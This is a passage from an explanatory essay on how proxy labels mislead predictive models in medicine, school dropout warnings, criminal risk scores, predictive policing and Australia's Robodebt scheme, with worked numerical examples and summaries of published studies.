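A model's accuracy can also fall because using it has helped patients. If the same hospital had first treated no one and then used the model to treat the patients with the worst outlook, its results would have moved from the second row of the table to the first. The AUC would have dropped from 0.71 to 0.60 while 20 more people survived. In this simple setting, the meaning of a change in AUC depends on who received treatment before and who receives it now.

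| Treated before | Treated with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with the better outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients with the better outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients with the worse outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients with the worse outlook | Harm | Benefit |

The pneumonia plan resembles the third row because all the patients had been in hospital and the model would have kept high-risk patients there. Deaths of asthma patients at home would have lowered the model's AUC, so monitoring might have exposed the error, but only after those deaths.

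In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would show that something has changed, because the model predicts 40 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20 percent survive after the change. But a model that saved lives would also fail this check. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch has changed no one's outcome. Either the same patients get the treatment as before, or the changes in treatment make no difference to the patients affected.

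Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, and real models use many facts, so the table is not a general guide. A more dependable check is to give the model to some randomly chosen clinicians and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues proposed such a trial for the pneumonia models.

### Clinicians' actions as inputs

Treatment can distort a model's inputs as well as its label. In the pneumonia data, hospitals recorded a blood test for kidney function as zero if the result was normal or missing. Caruana and colleagues found that a zero predicted lower risk and suggested that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. The input may therefore partly reflect a doctor's impression of the patient.

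Sicker patients do get tested more. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. Those in the fourth class of a standard scale of physical health, where higher classes mean sicker patients, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those in the healthiest class.

The timing of a test can also indicate how ill a patient is. *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined laboratory tests at two Boston hospitals. For 118 of the 174 tests compared, the timing of the order predicted three-year survival better than the result did. A blood test ordered at three in the morning often means that someone was too worried about the patient to wait. A model can therefore use the timing to predict survival without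 using the test result.

Lasko and colleagues defend the use of such clues in principle. A radiologist reading a scan also wants to know who ordered it and why. But the clues depend on local habits, so a model that relies on them may fail at a hospital that runs the same test on everyone each morning. They are also of little use in an alert meant to give doctors new information.

Sepsis alerts show the problem. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. Doctors suspect it in 80 of them and order a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. They also order one for 90 of the 900 patients without sepsis. An alert that goes off whenever doctors order a culture will catch 80 percent of the cases and give false alarms for only 10 percent of the other patients. But it will miss all 20 patients whose sepsis doctors did not suspect, and they are the ones an alert could help most.

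Evaluations of a widely used sepsis alert from Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, suggest that this happens in practice. Wong and others reported in 2021 that the alert's AUC was 0.63, well below the company's figures. Lasko and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to a more careful definition of sepsis, and van Amsterdam and colleagues note that an alert that prevents bad outcomes can also lower its own AUC. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) reports that at the University of Michigan the AUC was 0.87 when predictions from the whole hospital stay were counted, but 0.62 when only those made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis were. It fell close to 0.5, the value expected from guessing, for predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

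## Dropout risk as a measure of who would benefit from help

Many American schools predict which pupils will drop out and offer help to those at the highest risk. They use risk as a proxy for how much a pupil would gain from help. Risk and benefit can differ even when the predictions are perfect, because a school may have no help that would keep the pupils most likely to leave from dropping out.

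### Wisconsin's early warning system

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. Each year the system gave middle school pupils a score from 0 to 100, the estimated chance of graduating from high school within four years. The department's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* lists the main inputs as the previous year's attendance, suspensions and expulsions, moves between schools, and results in state English and maths tests. The models also used the pupil's school and demographic details. A score of 60 meant that 60 percent of similar pupils in earlier years had graduated on time.

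The department set a threshold of 78.5 and gave each score a margin of error, usually about 3 points. About 11 percent of pupils scored below the threshold even with the margin added, and were labelled "high risk". Another 6 percent, whose scores were within the margin of the threshold, were labelled "moderate risk". The department advised schools to act at once on high-risk pupils and turn to the others afterwards, but it also told staff to treat the score as a starting point and consider their local knowledge. Counsellors mostly used the labels to sort pupils entering ninth grade. Depending on the school, a high-risk label might lead to tutoring, counselling or something else.

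Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the dropout-risk scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders with whether they later graduated on time. Nearly 97 percent of low-risk pupils did, compared with 83 percent of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70 percent of high-risk pupils. The AUC was 0.80, so the system usually rated a pupil who graduated as lower risk than one who did not.

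However, the scores underestimated pupils' chances of graduating, and more so for White pupils. The graduation rate was 80 percent both for White pupils with scores of around 35 and for non-White pupils with scores of around 60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would therefore reach White pupils before non-White pupils who were equally likely to drop out.

To test whether the labels affected graduation, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just above and just below the cut-offs. These pupils had almost identical scores but different labels, so the label would probably be the cause of any jump in graduation rates at the cut-off. Being labelled high instead of moderate risk raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Being labelled moderate instead of low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7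 to 7.1). The data are therefore consistent with either a substantial benefit or no benefit.

Even a precise estimate would have applied only to pupils near the cut-offs. It could not have shown whether a pupil with a score of 30 gained more from the label than one with a score of 75, and a school would need to know that to justify helping the lowest-scoring pupils first.

### What the school alone predicts

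Perdomo and colleagues then trained two new models. One used everything on record, and the other used only facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and average test scores. The on-time graduation rate was 61 percent among the 11 percent of pupils whom the full model rated most at risk, and 68 percent among the 11 percent whom the school-level model rated most at risk. Adding data on individuals therefore identified a group only slightly less likely to graduate on time.

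They argue that help would do about as much good in either group, so the state could drop individual scores and direct resources to struggling schools. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that targeting schools was also "much more actionable". Some kinds of help, such as smaller classes, can only go to whole schools.

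This argument assumes that help works equally well in both groups, which nobody has measured. It also leaves out struggling pupils at good schools. A tenth of the pupils in the test data had less than a 90 percent predicted chance of graduating but were not on the school-level list.

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores in October 2023 while it considered what tools schools needed, and told districts to rely on local data.

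Trials of similar systems elsewhere have had mixed results. One randomly assigned 73 Midwestern schools to use an early warning system or carry on as before. Perdomo and colleagues report that after a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but suspensions and the share of pupils with low grade averages had not changed. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the system also reduced course failure. A year was too short to show whether more pupils would graduate. At Georgia State University, a six-year trial of advising guided by student data raised graduation by 7 percentage points. That trial tested the data and the advising together, so it does not show how much the predictions contributed.

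### Risk and benefit

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, set out the difference between risk and benefit formally. Let Y(0) be 1 if a pupil would drop out without help and 0 if not, and let Y(1) be the same for the pupil with help. For pupils with recorded features x,

risk(x) = P(Y(0) = 1 | x)

benefit(x) = P(Y(0) = 1 | x) − P(Y(1) = 1 | x)

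A risk model estimates only the first term of the benefit, which sets an upper limit on the benefit. If a pupil's risk is 80 percent, help could lower it by up to 80 percentage points, have no effect, or raise it. Wisconsin's score did not quite measure risk either, because some of the earlier pupils had received help. A group that schools had helped well could therefore appear to be at low risk, like the asthma patients in the pneumonia data.

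Suppose a school has 100 places on a tutoring programme and two groups of 100 pupils. Many in the first group have already taken full-time jobs to support their families. Most in the second are failing a single maths course.

| Group | Drop out without tutoring | Drop out with tutoring | Dropouts that 100 places prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 78% | 2 |
| Second | 40% | 25% | 15 |

A school that ranks pupils by risk will give every tutoring place to the first group and prevent 2 dropouts instead of 15. As with the city's potholes, a better forecast of dropout risk would not fix this. The best way for the school to learn how much tutoring helps each group would be to offer it to randomly chosen pupils in both.

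### Predictors mistaken for levers

Ranking pupils by risk can send help to the wrong people. Schools can also choose the wrong kind of help if they assume that changing a predictor will change the outcome. Wisconsin's dashboard rated pupils separately on attendance, behaviour, mobility and test results, which the department called "malleable domains". A pupil who missed more than 20 days of school was rated high-risk for attendance. The model reflected only the fact that absent pupils drop out more often. This doesn't show that better attendance would lower the pupil's risk, though a counsellor might naturally conclude that it would.

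Suppose 100 pupils are often absent, 50 because of a crisis at home and 50 because their bus is unreliable. Of the pupils in crisis, 30 will drop out whether or not they come to class. Of the others, 10 will drop out, and a better bus service would reduce that to 5. Getting all 100 pupils to school would therefore prevent 5 dropouts. If we instead estimated the effect by comparing their 40 dropouts with the 10 among 100 pupils who attend more regularly, we would get 30, because the crisis is a confounder that causes both absence and dropping out.

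School mobility is an even less promising target for intervention. A pupil who changed schools twice in a year may have done so because the family was evicted, and a rule against transfers would not restore the family's housing.

The same caution applies to the school-level model. Poor families in Wisconsin are concentrated in a few urban districts, so a pupil's school may predict graduation partly because it indicates how much money the family has. The strength of the prediction does not show how many more pupils would graduate if their schools had bigger budgets. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is finding help that reliably works, since identifying the pupils who need it is fairly easy.

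### Experiments that compare risk with benefit

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) uses data from a randomized experiment, which Wisconsin lacked. In 2017, the City University of New York and the organization ideas42 randomly chose half of 25,167 community college students to receive extra texts and emails about renewing their federal financial aid. The messages raised the share who filed the renewal form by the recommended deadline from 37 to 43 percent.

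Because the reminders were assigned at random, Athey and colleagues could estimate what would have happened if the university had reminded only half of the students, chosen by different rules. They tested each rule on students whose outcomes had not been used to build it.

| Students who get reminders | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% |
| A random half | 50% |
| The half least likely to file without a reminder | Less than a third |
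| The half with the largest effects, estimated directly from the experiment | 68% |
| The half with the largest effects, estimated from their chance of filing | About 75% |

Sending reminders to the students who seemed to need them most worked less well than sending them to students chosen at random. Some of the students who seemed most in need had probably left college, and reminders had less effect on students who were no longer enrolled. Athey and colleagues suggest that a light nudge works best on people who are already close to acting.

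For the most successful rule, Athey and colleagues predicted each student's chance of filing without a reminder and assumed that a reminder multiplied everyone's odds of filing by the same factor. If that factor were 1.5, a reminder would raise a 50 percent chance of filing by 10 percentage points, a 10 percent chance by about 4, and a 90 percent chance by about 3. The rule therefore favours students with a middling chance of filing. It may not suit other kinds of help, and filing by a deadline is only a step towards staying in college.

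Companies face a similar choice when they try to stop customers from leaving. Eva Ascarza used data from a mobile phone company and a membership organization to compare two ways of choosing whom to contact. In her simulations, contacting the customers most likely to respond kept more customers than contacting those most likely to leave (Grewal, 2019, *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*).

Contact can even drive customers away. Ascarza and two colleagues ran an experiment with 65,000 mobile phone users in South America, according to Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone*. The company encouraged some of them to switch to plans that would cost them less. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* reports that 10 percent of these customers left within three months, compared with 6 percent of those the company did not contact. The experiment did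 not compare ways of choosing which customers to contact, but it shows that well-meant help can backfire.

The same gap between risk and benefit exists in public programmes. An American scheme scored people by how long they were likely to claim unemployment benefits and required those with high scores to attend job services. Liu and colleagues describe a 2003 study by Dan Black and others, who improved the predictions but found that the predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

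*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) studied a charity's cash payments to households in Kenya. It concluded that choosing households only by their level of poverty was unattractive unless the decision maker had an extremely strong preference for redistribution. The 2022 working paper by Haushofer and colleagues warned that simpler prediction models could lead to different conclusions, so the result depends partly on how well researchers can estimate the benefits.

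### When it makes sense to help the riskiest

If help reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion, the people at highest risk do gain the most. With k as that proportion,

benefit(x) = k × risk(x),

so ranking by risk and ranking by benefit give the same order. A mentoring programme that prevented a quarter of dropouts at every level of risk would lower the first group's rate from 80 to 60 percent and the second group's from 40 to 30. A hundred places would then prevent 20 dropouts in the first group and 10 in the second.

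Whether the people most likely to drop out benefit most from help depends on the help. In a study of blood pressure treatment, Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023) present the choice between "high-risk" and "high-benefit" patients as a trade-off, which implies that the two groups can differ. *Target the Ego or Target the Group* reports that phone calls to customers who were likely to leave reduced the share who left by 1.9 percentage points, from 17.2 percent. This shows that calling high-risk customers can work, but not that calling other customers would have had less effect.

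Liu and colleagues studied Cook County, Illinois, where officials used risk scores to recommend supervision for people awaiting trial. Supervision appeared to prevent somewhat more missed court dates among higher-risk defendants, as it must for ranking by risk to make sense. But the estimated effects were larger for White non-Hispanic defendants than for others, so a single risk cut-off would not have selected the people whom supervision helped most.

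Prediction is also enough when help is so effective that differences between people hardly matter. Liu and colleagues suggest that large cash payments to prevent homelessness in Los Angeles could be an example. If the money nearly always keeps people housed, administrators only need to predict who would otherwise lose their home.

Schools also have practical reasons to use risk. They can estimate it from ordinary records, while estimates of benefit usually require an experiment and are often noisy even then. Staff may also disregard estimates of benefit. In one large pilot, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended the employment programme with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored it.

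Need can be a reason to help someone even if another person would gain more. A school might decide that it owes most to the pupils with the worst prospects. In the tutoring example, that choice means 13 fewer graduations for every 100 places, so to justify it the school would have to value a graduation in the first group more than seven and a half times as much as one in the second. Some people may accept that trade-off, but a school that looks only at risk scores will not know how many graduations it is giving up. Liu and colleagues want institutions to defend such priorities openly on moral grounds instead of assuming that they are efficient.

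How much a pupil benefits also depends on what help the school offers. Tutoring does little for a pupil who has left to earn money, but a grant that replaced the wages might help a great deal. A school that ranked pupils only by how much tutoring would help them could give up on those who left to work without ever trying a grant.

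## Arrests as a measure of crime

American courts use scores that predict whether a defendant will offend again, and some police forces have used software that forecasts where crimes will happen. No court or police force learns of every crime, so developers build both tools from police records, in which arrests and reports stand in for crime. These records depend on what the police did as well as what offenders did, and a forecast can change where the police go next.

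### From an offence to a data point

Several things have to happen before an offence becomes an arrest or a charge, and police choices affect all of them to some degree.

| Step | Who decides | Where police choices enter |
|---|---|---|
| Police learn of the offence | A victim or witness reports it, or officers find it | Where officers patrol and whom they stop |
| It enters the crime records | The police | Whether they believe the report and how they classify it |
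| Arrest | Officers, often with help from victims and witnesses | How hard they investigate, and whether they settle for a warning |
| Charge | Usually a prosecutor | What evidence they collect |

The public reports most of the burglaries that police know about, so burglary records depend little on where officers were. Drug possession usually has no victim to report it, and officers find much of it by stopping and searching people, so possession records partly reflect whom they searched.

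Most offences never lead to an arrest. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites a national survey in which victims said police had heard about only two in five violent crimes in 2019. In the 16 states the paper covers, about half of recorded assaults led to an arrest. If victims report assaults about as often as other violent crimes, there are roughly 20 arrests for every 100 assaults.

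### Scores for defendants

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. According to *Psychological AI*, American courts had consulted it for more than a million defendants by 2023. Jacobs and Wallach explain that it draws on official records and interviews about criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of delinquency, and gives a score from 1 to 10. Its documentation defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years." This definition excludes people who commit a crime but escape arrest, and includes people whom police arrest by mistake.

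In the best-known dispute about COMPAS, both sides largely ignored this definition. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were not rearrested, the tool had rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than White defendants. Critics replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Researchers then proved that an imperfect score cannot meet both standards if the groups' rearrest rates differ. As Fogliato and colleagues point out, much of this work treats rearrest as reoffending.

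Some researchers think arrests are a safe measure of violent crime, where police have less discretion and the racial mix of people arrested roughly matches what victims report in surveys. Fogliato and colleagues tested this on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police recorded between 2007 and 2016. All involved one victim and one offender, each listed as Black or White. The table gives the share of these incidents that led to an arrest.

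| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Much of the racial gap reflects where the offences took place. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54 percent in Nashville. Within each city, the rates for Black and White offenders were similar. But Memphis accounted for 51 percent of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5 percent of those by White offenders, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide rate for Black offenders.

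Police may put less effort into cases in Black neighbourhoods, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Fogliato and colleagues could not separate these explanations. Some forces may also fail to report incidents that did not lead to an arrest, which would inflate their recorded arrest rates.

Suppose two people leave jail, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, and each commits a simple assault that police hear about. The one in Nashville is about twice as likely to have a new arrest on record, so a score trained on the whole state's rearrests will tend to understate the risk posed by people like the one in Memphis. For drug and traffic offences, the error is probably the opposite, because earlier studies found that police arrest members of racial minorities more readily for them. A single correction for race would make one of these errors worse. Because so few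 rapes lead to an arrest, a score trained on rearrests can also understate the risk posed by sex offenders.

### Selective labels

Courts can observe rearrest only among people they release. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) expresses this as a product. Let D be 1 if a judge releases a defendant and 0 if not, and let R be 1 if police would rearrest the defendant after release. The outcome on record is

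Y = D × R,

which is 0 for everyone in jail, whatever they would have done outside. If developers keep these zeros, their model will learn that the people judges feared most are harmless, much as the pneumonia models learned that asthma was protective. If they drop the detained defendants, the model will learn only from people whom a judge thought safe enough to release. *The Selective Labels Problem*, the 2017 paper that gave this difficulty its name, notes that released defendants are not a random sample. Judges, like the loan officers who interviewed applicants, may also act on things that never reach the database, so the defendants they release may be safer than detained defendants with the same records.

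*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that the standard statistical corrections often fail even when the database contains everything the judges knew. If judges detain every defendant of a certain kind, an analyst has no released defendants of that kind to give extra weight.

Many courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how researchers use these differences. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and police rearrest 6 of the 60. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 similar defendants and police rearrest 18 of the 90. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, then the 30 additional people account for 12 rearrests, a rate of 40 percent,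 compared with 10 percent for the 60 whom both judges would release.

This still leaves 10 defendants whom neither judge would release. Police might have rearrested none of them or all of them, so the rate for the whole group lies between 18 and 28 percent. To narrow that range, researchers need further assumptions. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using the experts' own judgment as the label where experts consistently agree, which here would mean counting all 10 as dangerous. That helps if the judges are right, but it builds any mistake they share into the model.

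Better methods still require assumptions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, welcomes more efficient techniques that Ben-Michael and colleagues tried out in criminal justice. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact answers only where the recorded facts account for judges' decisions and every kind of defendant has some chance of release. When judges know more than the database contains, its method gives a range of possible answers.

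### When more information makes a score worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that adding features to a model can make its predictions worse when the label is a proxy. Their main example is adding a defendant's neighbourhood to a model that predicts rearrest. Developers often include every feature they have because they expect the model to ignore the useless ones.

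Suppose Carl and Dan each had 3 arrests last year. Police make an arrest for half of all offences in Carl's neighbourhood and a quarter in Dan's, so Carl probably committed about 6 offences and Dan about 12. Suppose also that people in both neighbourhoods average 4 offences a year, and that people typically move halfway back to that average by the following year.

| | Arrests last year | Offences last year | Offences next year | Arrests next year |
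|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl (heavy policing) | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Dan (light policing) | 3 | 12 | 8 | 2 |

A model given only the two men's past arrests will predict about 2.25 arrests for each. If developers add neighbourhood as an input, the model will predict arrests more accurately, but it will rate Carl as riskier even though Dan will commit more offences.

Past arrests have two causes here, offending and policing. Among people with the same number of arrests, those who live under heavier policing must have offended less. Statisticians call a variable with two causes a *collider*, and holding it fixed can create a correlation between causes that are otherwise unrelated.

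To state the general rule, let X be the features already in the model, Z the extra feature, Y rearrest and Y* actual offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that adding Z increases the average squared error in predicting Y* if, on average among people with the same X,

cov(Z, Y) and cov(Z, Y*) have opposite signs,

where cov, the covariance, is positive if two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The proof assumes that Z has a straight-line effect on the prediction. The same conclusion holds if Z is unrelated to offending but still changes the prediction. If the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise, however, the usual advice is right and more features help.

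Developers can check the first sign in their records but not the second, because nobody records Y*. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrated the problem with 25,918 felony cases from a large American county, training their models on real rearrests and simulating the offending. Adding whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area made the score worse when they assumed that people arrested there were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest history, and better when they assumed those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The choice of features therefore depends on an assumption about crime that developers cannot check in the records.

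Health data offer a firmer test because they include illness as well as cost. Using the artificial patient records released after the 2019 study of hospital costs, researchers trained two models to predict spending. One used 150 features, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. The second model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, whatever the size of the programme.

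### Forecasts of where crime will occur

PredPol was one of the largest American sellers of crime forecasts for particular places. Its software divided a city into small squares and predicted each day which ones had the highest risk. The published formula comes from the study of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the predicted rate of crime in a square at time t, and μ is the square's background rate. Each earlier recorded crime, at time tᵢ, adds an amount that fades over time. θ sets how much each crime adds overall, and ω how fast the effect fades. The formula uses no information about residents, but it counts only recorded crimes. Los Angeles stopped using the software in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023.

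In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the formula on drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without relying on the police, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's residents. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but in the 2010 police records, two largely non-white and low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. Lum and Isaac ran the formula for every day of 2011 and found that it would have sent extra patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

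The simulation then added 20 percent to the recorded crimes in each square on the days when the formula selected it, on the assumption that extra patrols would find more crime. When the formula used these records, the gap in predicted crime between the selected squares and the rest kept growing. Because the 20 percent was an assumption, the simulation shows which way the error grows but not how fast it would grow in a real city.

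Critics objected that people do not always use drugs where they live. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that most drug use takes place indoors, often at home, and that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents involved possession. The reply is weaker for drug dealing, which may really be concentrated on certain streets. PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime. The company told Mic, in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that police could enforce drug laws selectively, so it agreed with its critics that drug crime records were weak.

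### How patrols confirm their own records

A feedback loop between arrests and patrols can preserve an old mistake even if every officer is fair. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of a crime that only patrols discover. The police start with 70 patrols in the first district and 30 in the second, and each patrol makes one arrest. If the police divide next year's patrols in proportion to this year's arrests, they will again send 70 and 30. Each year's arrests will seem to confirm that the first district has more crime, and more years of data will not reveal that the two districts have equal amounts.

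The split persists because the two districts have equal crime and the police assign patrols in exact proportion to arrests. If the police instead send every patrol to the district with more arrests, the split becomes 100 to 0 after one year, with no arrests recorded in the second district.

The feedback can also run away under proportional patrols if one district has slightly more crime. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the process as drawing coloured balls from an urn. Each draw sends an officer to the district of that colour, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour is added. With equal crime, the long-run split is random but depends on the starting counts. If the urn starts with 70 and 30 balls, most runs will settle with between 60 and 80 percent of patrols in the first district. But if officers find crime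 on 10 percent of visits to one district and 11 percent of visits to the other, the second eventually gets all the patrols, whereas a share proportional to its crime would be about 52 percent.

A simpler version, in which each year's patrols are divided according to the previous year's arrests alone, shows why. The ratio of patrols in the second district to patrols in the first grows by a tenth every year. Even if the second district starts with 30 of the 100 patrols, it overtakes the first in the ninth year and continues to gain. This can happen without any difference in crime, because officers who search people more readily in one district will also make more arrests per patrol there.

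Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people can report crimes in places that police do not visit. Suppose one of two districts has twice as much crime as the other, residents' reports follow the same two-to-one ratio, and reports and patrol discoveries carry equal weight. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, the district with more crime ends up with 73 percent of patrols instead of the 67 percent that would match its share of crime.

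Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some records of the crimes that patrols discover, and a larger share of them where patrols are more common. With patrols split 70 to 30, the police would keep 30 percent of the first district's records and 70 percent of the second's. That leaves 70 × 0.3 = 21 in the first and 30 × 0.7 = 21 in the second, so the districts correctly look equal. The correction for clicks works the same way, giving more weight per click to a result that few people examine. In their simulations based on the Oakland data, the change brought PredPol's forecasts close to the correct split on average, though they remained noisy. The remedy assumes that patrols and residents would both reveal crime at its true rate. It would not correct for officers who search more people in one district than in another.

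### The case for using police records

PredPol's defenders say that forecasts of burglary and car theft can rely on reports from victims. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler used a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions to test whether such forecasts affected whom police arrested. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol. Between 2011 and 2013, officers received a daily map of 20 small areas to patrol when they had time. Each day's map came at random from either the software or a human analyst, and the officers did not know which.

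The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between software days and the other days. In the areas on the maps, police made about twice as many arrests on software days, but the areas mapped on those days also had more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and lower on software days in the third.

This is good evidence that the software did not make arrests much more unequal than the analysts did, but weaker evidence that either was fair, since the analysts also relied on police data. The trial also could not have detected a slow feedback loop, because the software and the analysts took turns in the same districts and any new records were available to both.

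Lum argues that neighbourhoods differ in how much crime victims report, so a forecast built on those reports can still send patrols to the wrong places. But a burglary victim can call the police without a patrol having been there, which removes the main cause of the loop. The objection to measuring crime by arrests is therefore much stronger for drug crime than for burglary.

The alternative to a risk score is a judge who still sees the defendant's arrest record. One such score, COMPAS, is not much better than an untrained person at predicting rearrest. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which 400 people recruited online read short descriptions of real defendants. Their predictions were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS.

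Other algorithms have done better against judges. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) found that judges seem to treat irrelevant details as informative. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions in which judges could override an algorithm's recommendation, and found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

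These comparisons show that courts would still make mistakes and rely on biased records without scores, but not that the scores measure crime, because pretrial misconduct usually includes new arrests. It also includes failure to appear in court, which the court can record for every released defendant without relying on patrols. A score that predicted only failure to appear would still have selective labels, but it would not use arrests as its label.

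## Mismatched records as evidence of benefit debt and fraud

Benefit agencies often compare the earnings claimants report with the wages employers report paying them. A mismatch is a good reason to ask questions, but Australia treated it as proof of a debt and Michigan as proof of fraud. The mismatch was a proxy for the construct, which was an overpayment in Australia and a deliberate lie in Michigan. Both governments wrongly accused tens of thousands of people, even though many of the figures in the records were correct.

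### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australia pays its main working-age benefits fortnightly, and the law bases each payment on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. But employers reported each worker's earnings to the tax office as a single total for a year or part of a year. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Department of Human Services used these totals to look for overpayments, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The scheme applied a fixed rule and did not use machine learning.

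The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Tasmanian Times, 2023) describes how the department compared employers' totals with recipients' own declarations and identified 866,857 possible overpayments over three financial years. The department told recipients to go online and explain the difference. If someone did not reply, could not explain it or confirmed the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year. Wherever the average was too high for the benefit paid, the department claimed the apparent overpayment as a debt and could add a 10 percent penalty.

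The department had compared the same records for years, but only to choose cases for staff to examine. Staff took about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for detailed pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the average themselves, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

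Averaging gives the right answer only if pay is steady. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, tested this assumption for the Royal Commission and summarized the results on Austaxpolicy. Among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3 percent of those on youth payments had a stable income over the financial year, compared with about 5 percent of those on the main unemployment benefit and 5 to 10 percent of those on parenting payments. Most of the others had large swings in pay, and more than 80 percent at some point earned over A$200 a fortnight more or less than their average.

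### An honest and a dishonest claim with the same records

Suppose Mia earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then loses her job, claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the financial year and truthfully reports no pay. Her employer reports A$26,000, and

26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight.

Mia therefore appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight for which she reported nothing. Suppose also that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. Someone earning A$1,000 would be entitled to A$50, so the department concludes that it overpaid her by A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all.

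Tom earns A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. He claims the same benefit for the last 13 fortnights and falsely reports no pay.

| | Mia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in each of the first 13 fortnights | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Pay in each of the last 13, while on benefit | 0 | A$1,000 |
| Pay reported while on benefit | 0 | 0 |
| Employer's total for the year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Debt according to averaging | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
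| True debt | 0 | A$5,850 |

The department has identical records for Mia and Tom, so no formula could tell them apart. The department would need to know when each of them earned the money. Averaging can also understate a real debt. If Tom had worked only during the 13 fortnights in which he claimed, his average would be A$500 and the calculated debt A$2,600, less than half of what he owed.

Mia's case closely resembles that of Deanna Amato, who brought the test case against Robodebt. Amato worked full-time for the first half of a financial year and then received a student benefit, but the department spread her wages over the whole year. This assigned the correct amount to the wrong period, as happened with the British worker whose two pay packets fell in one month.

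### Rulings and compensation

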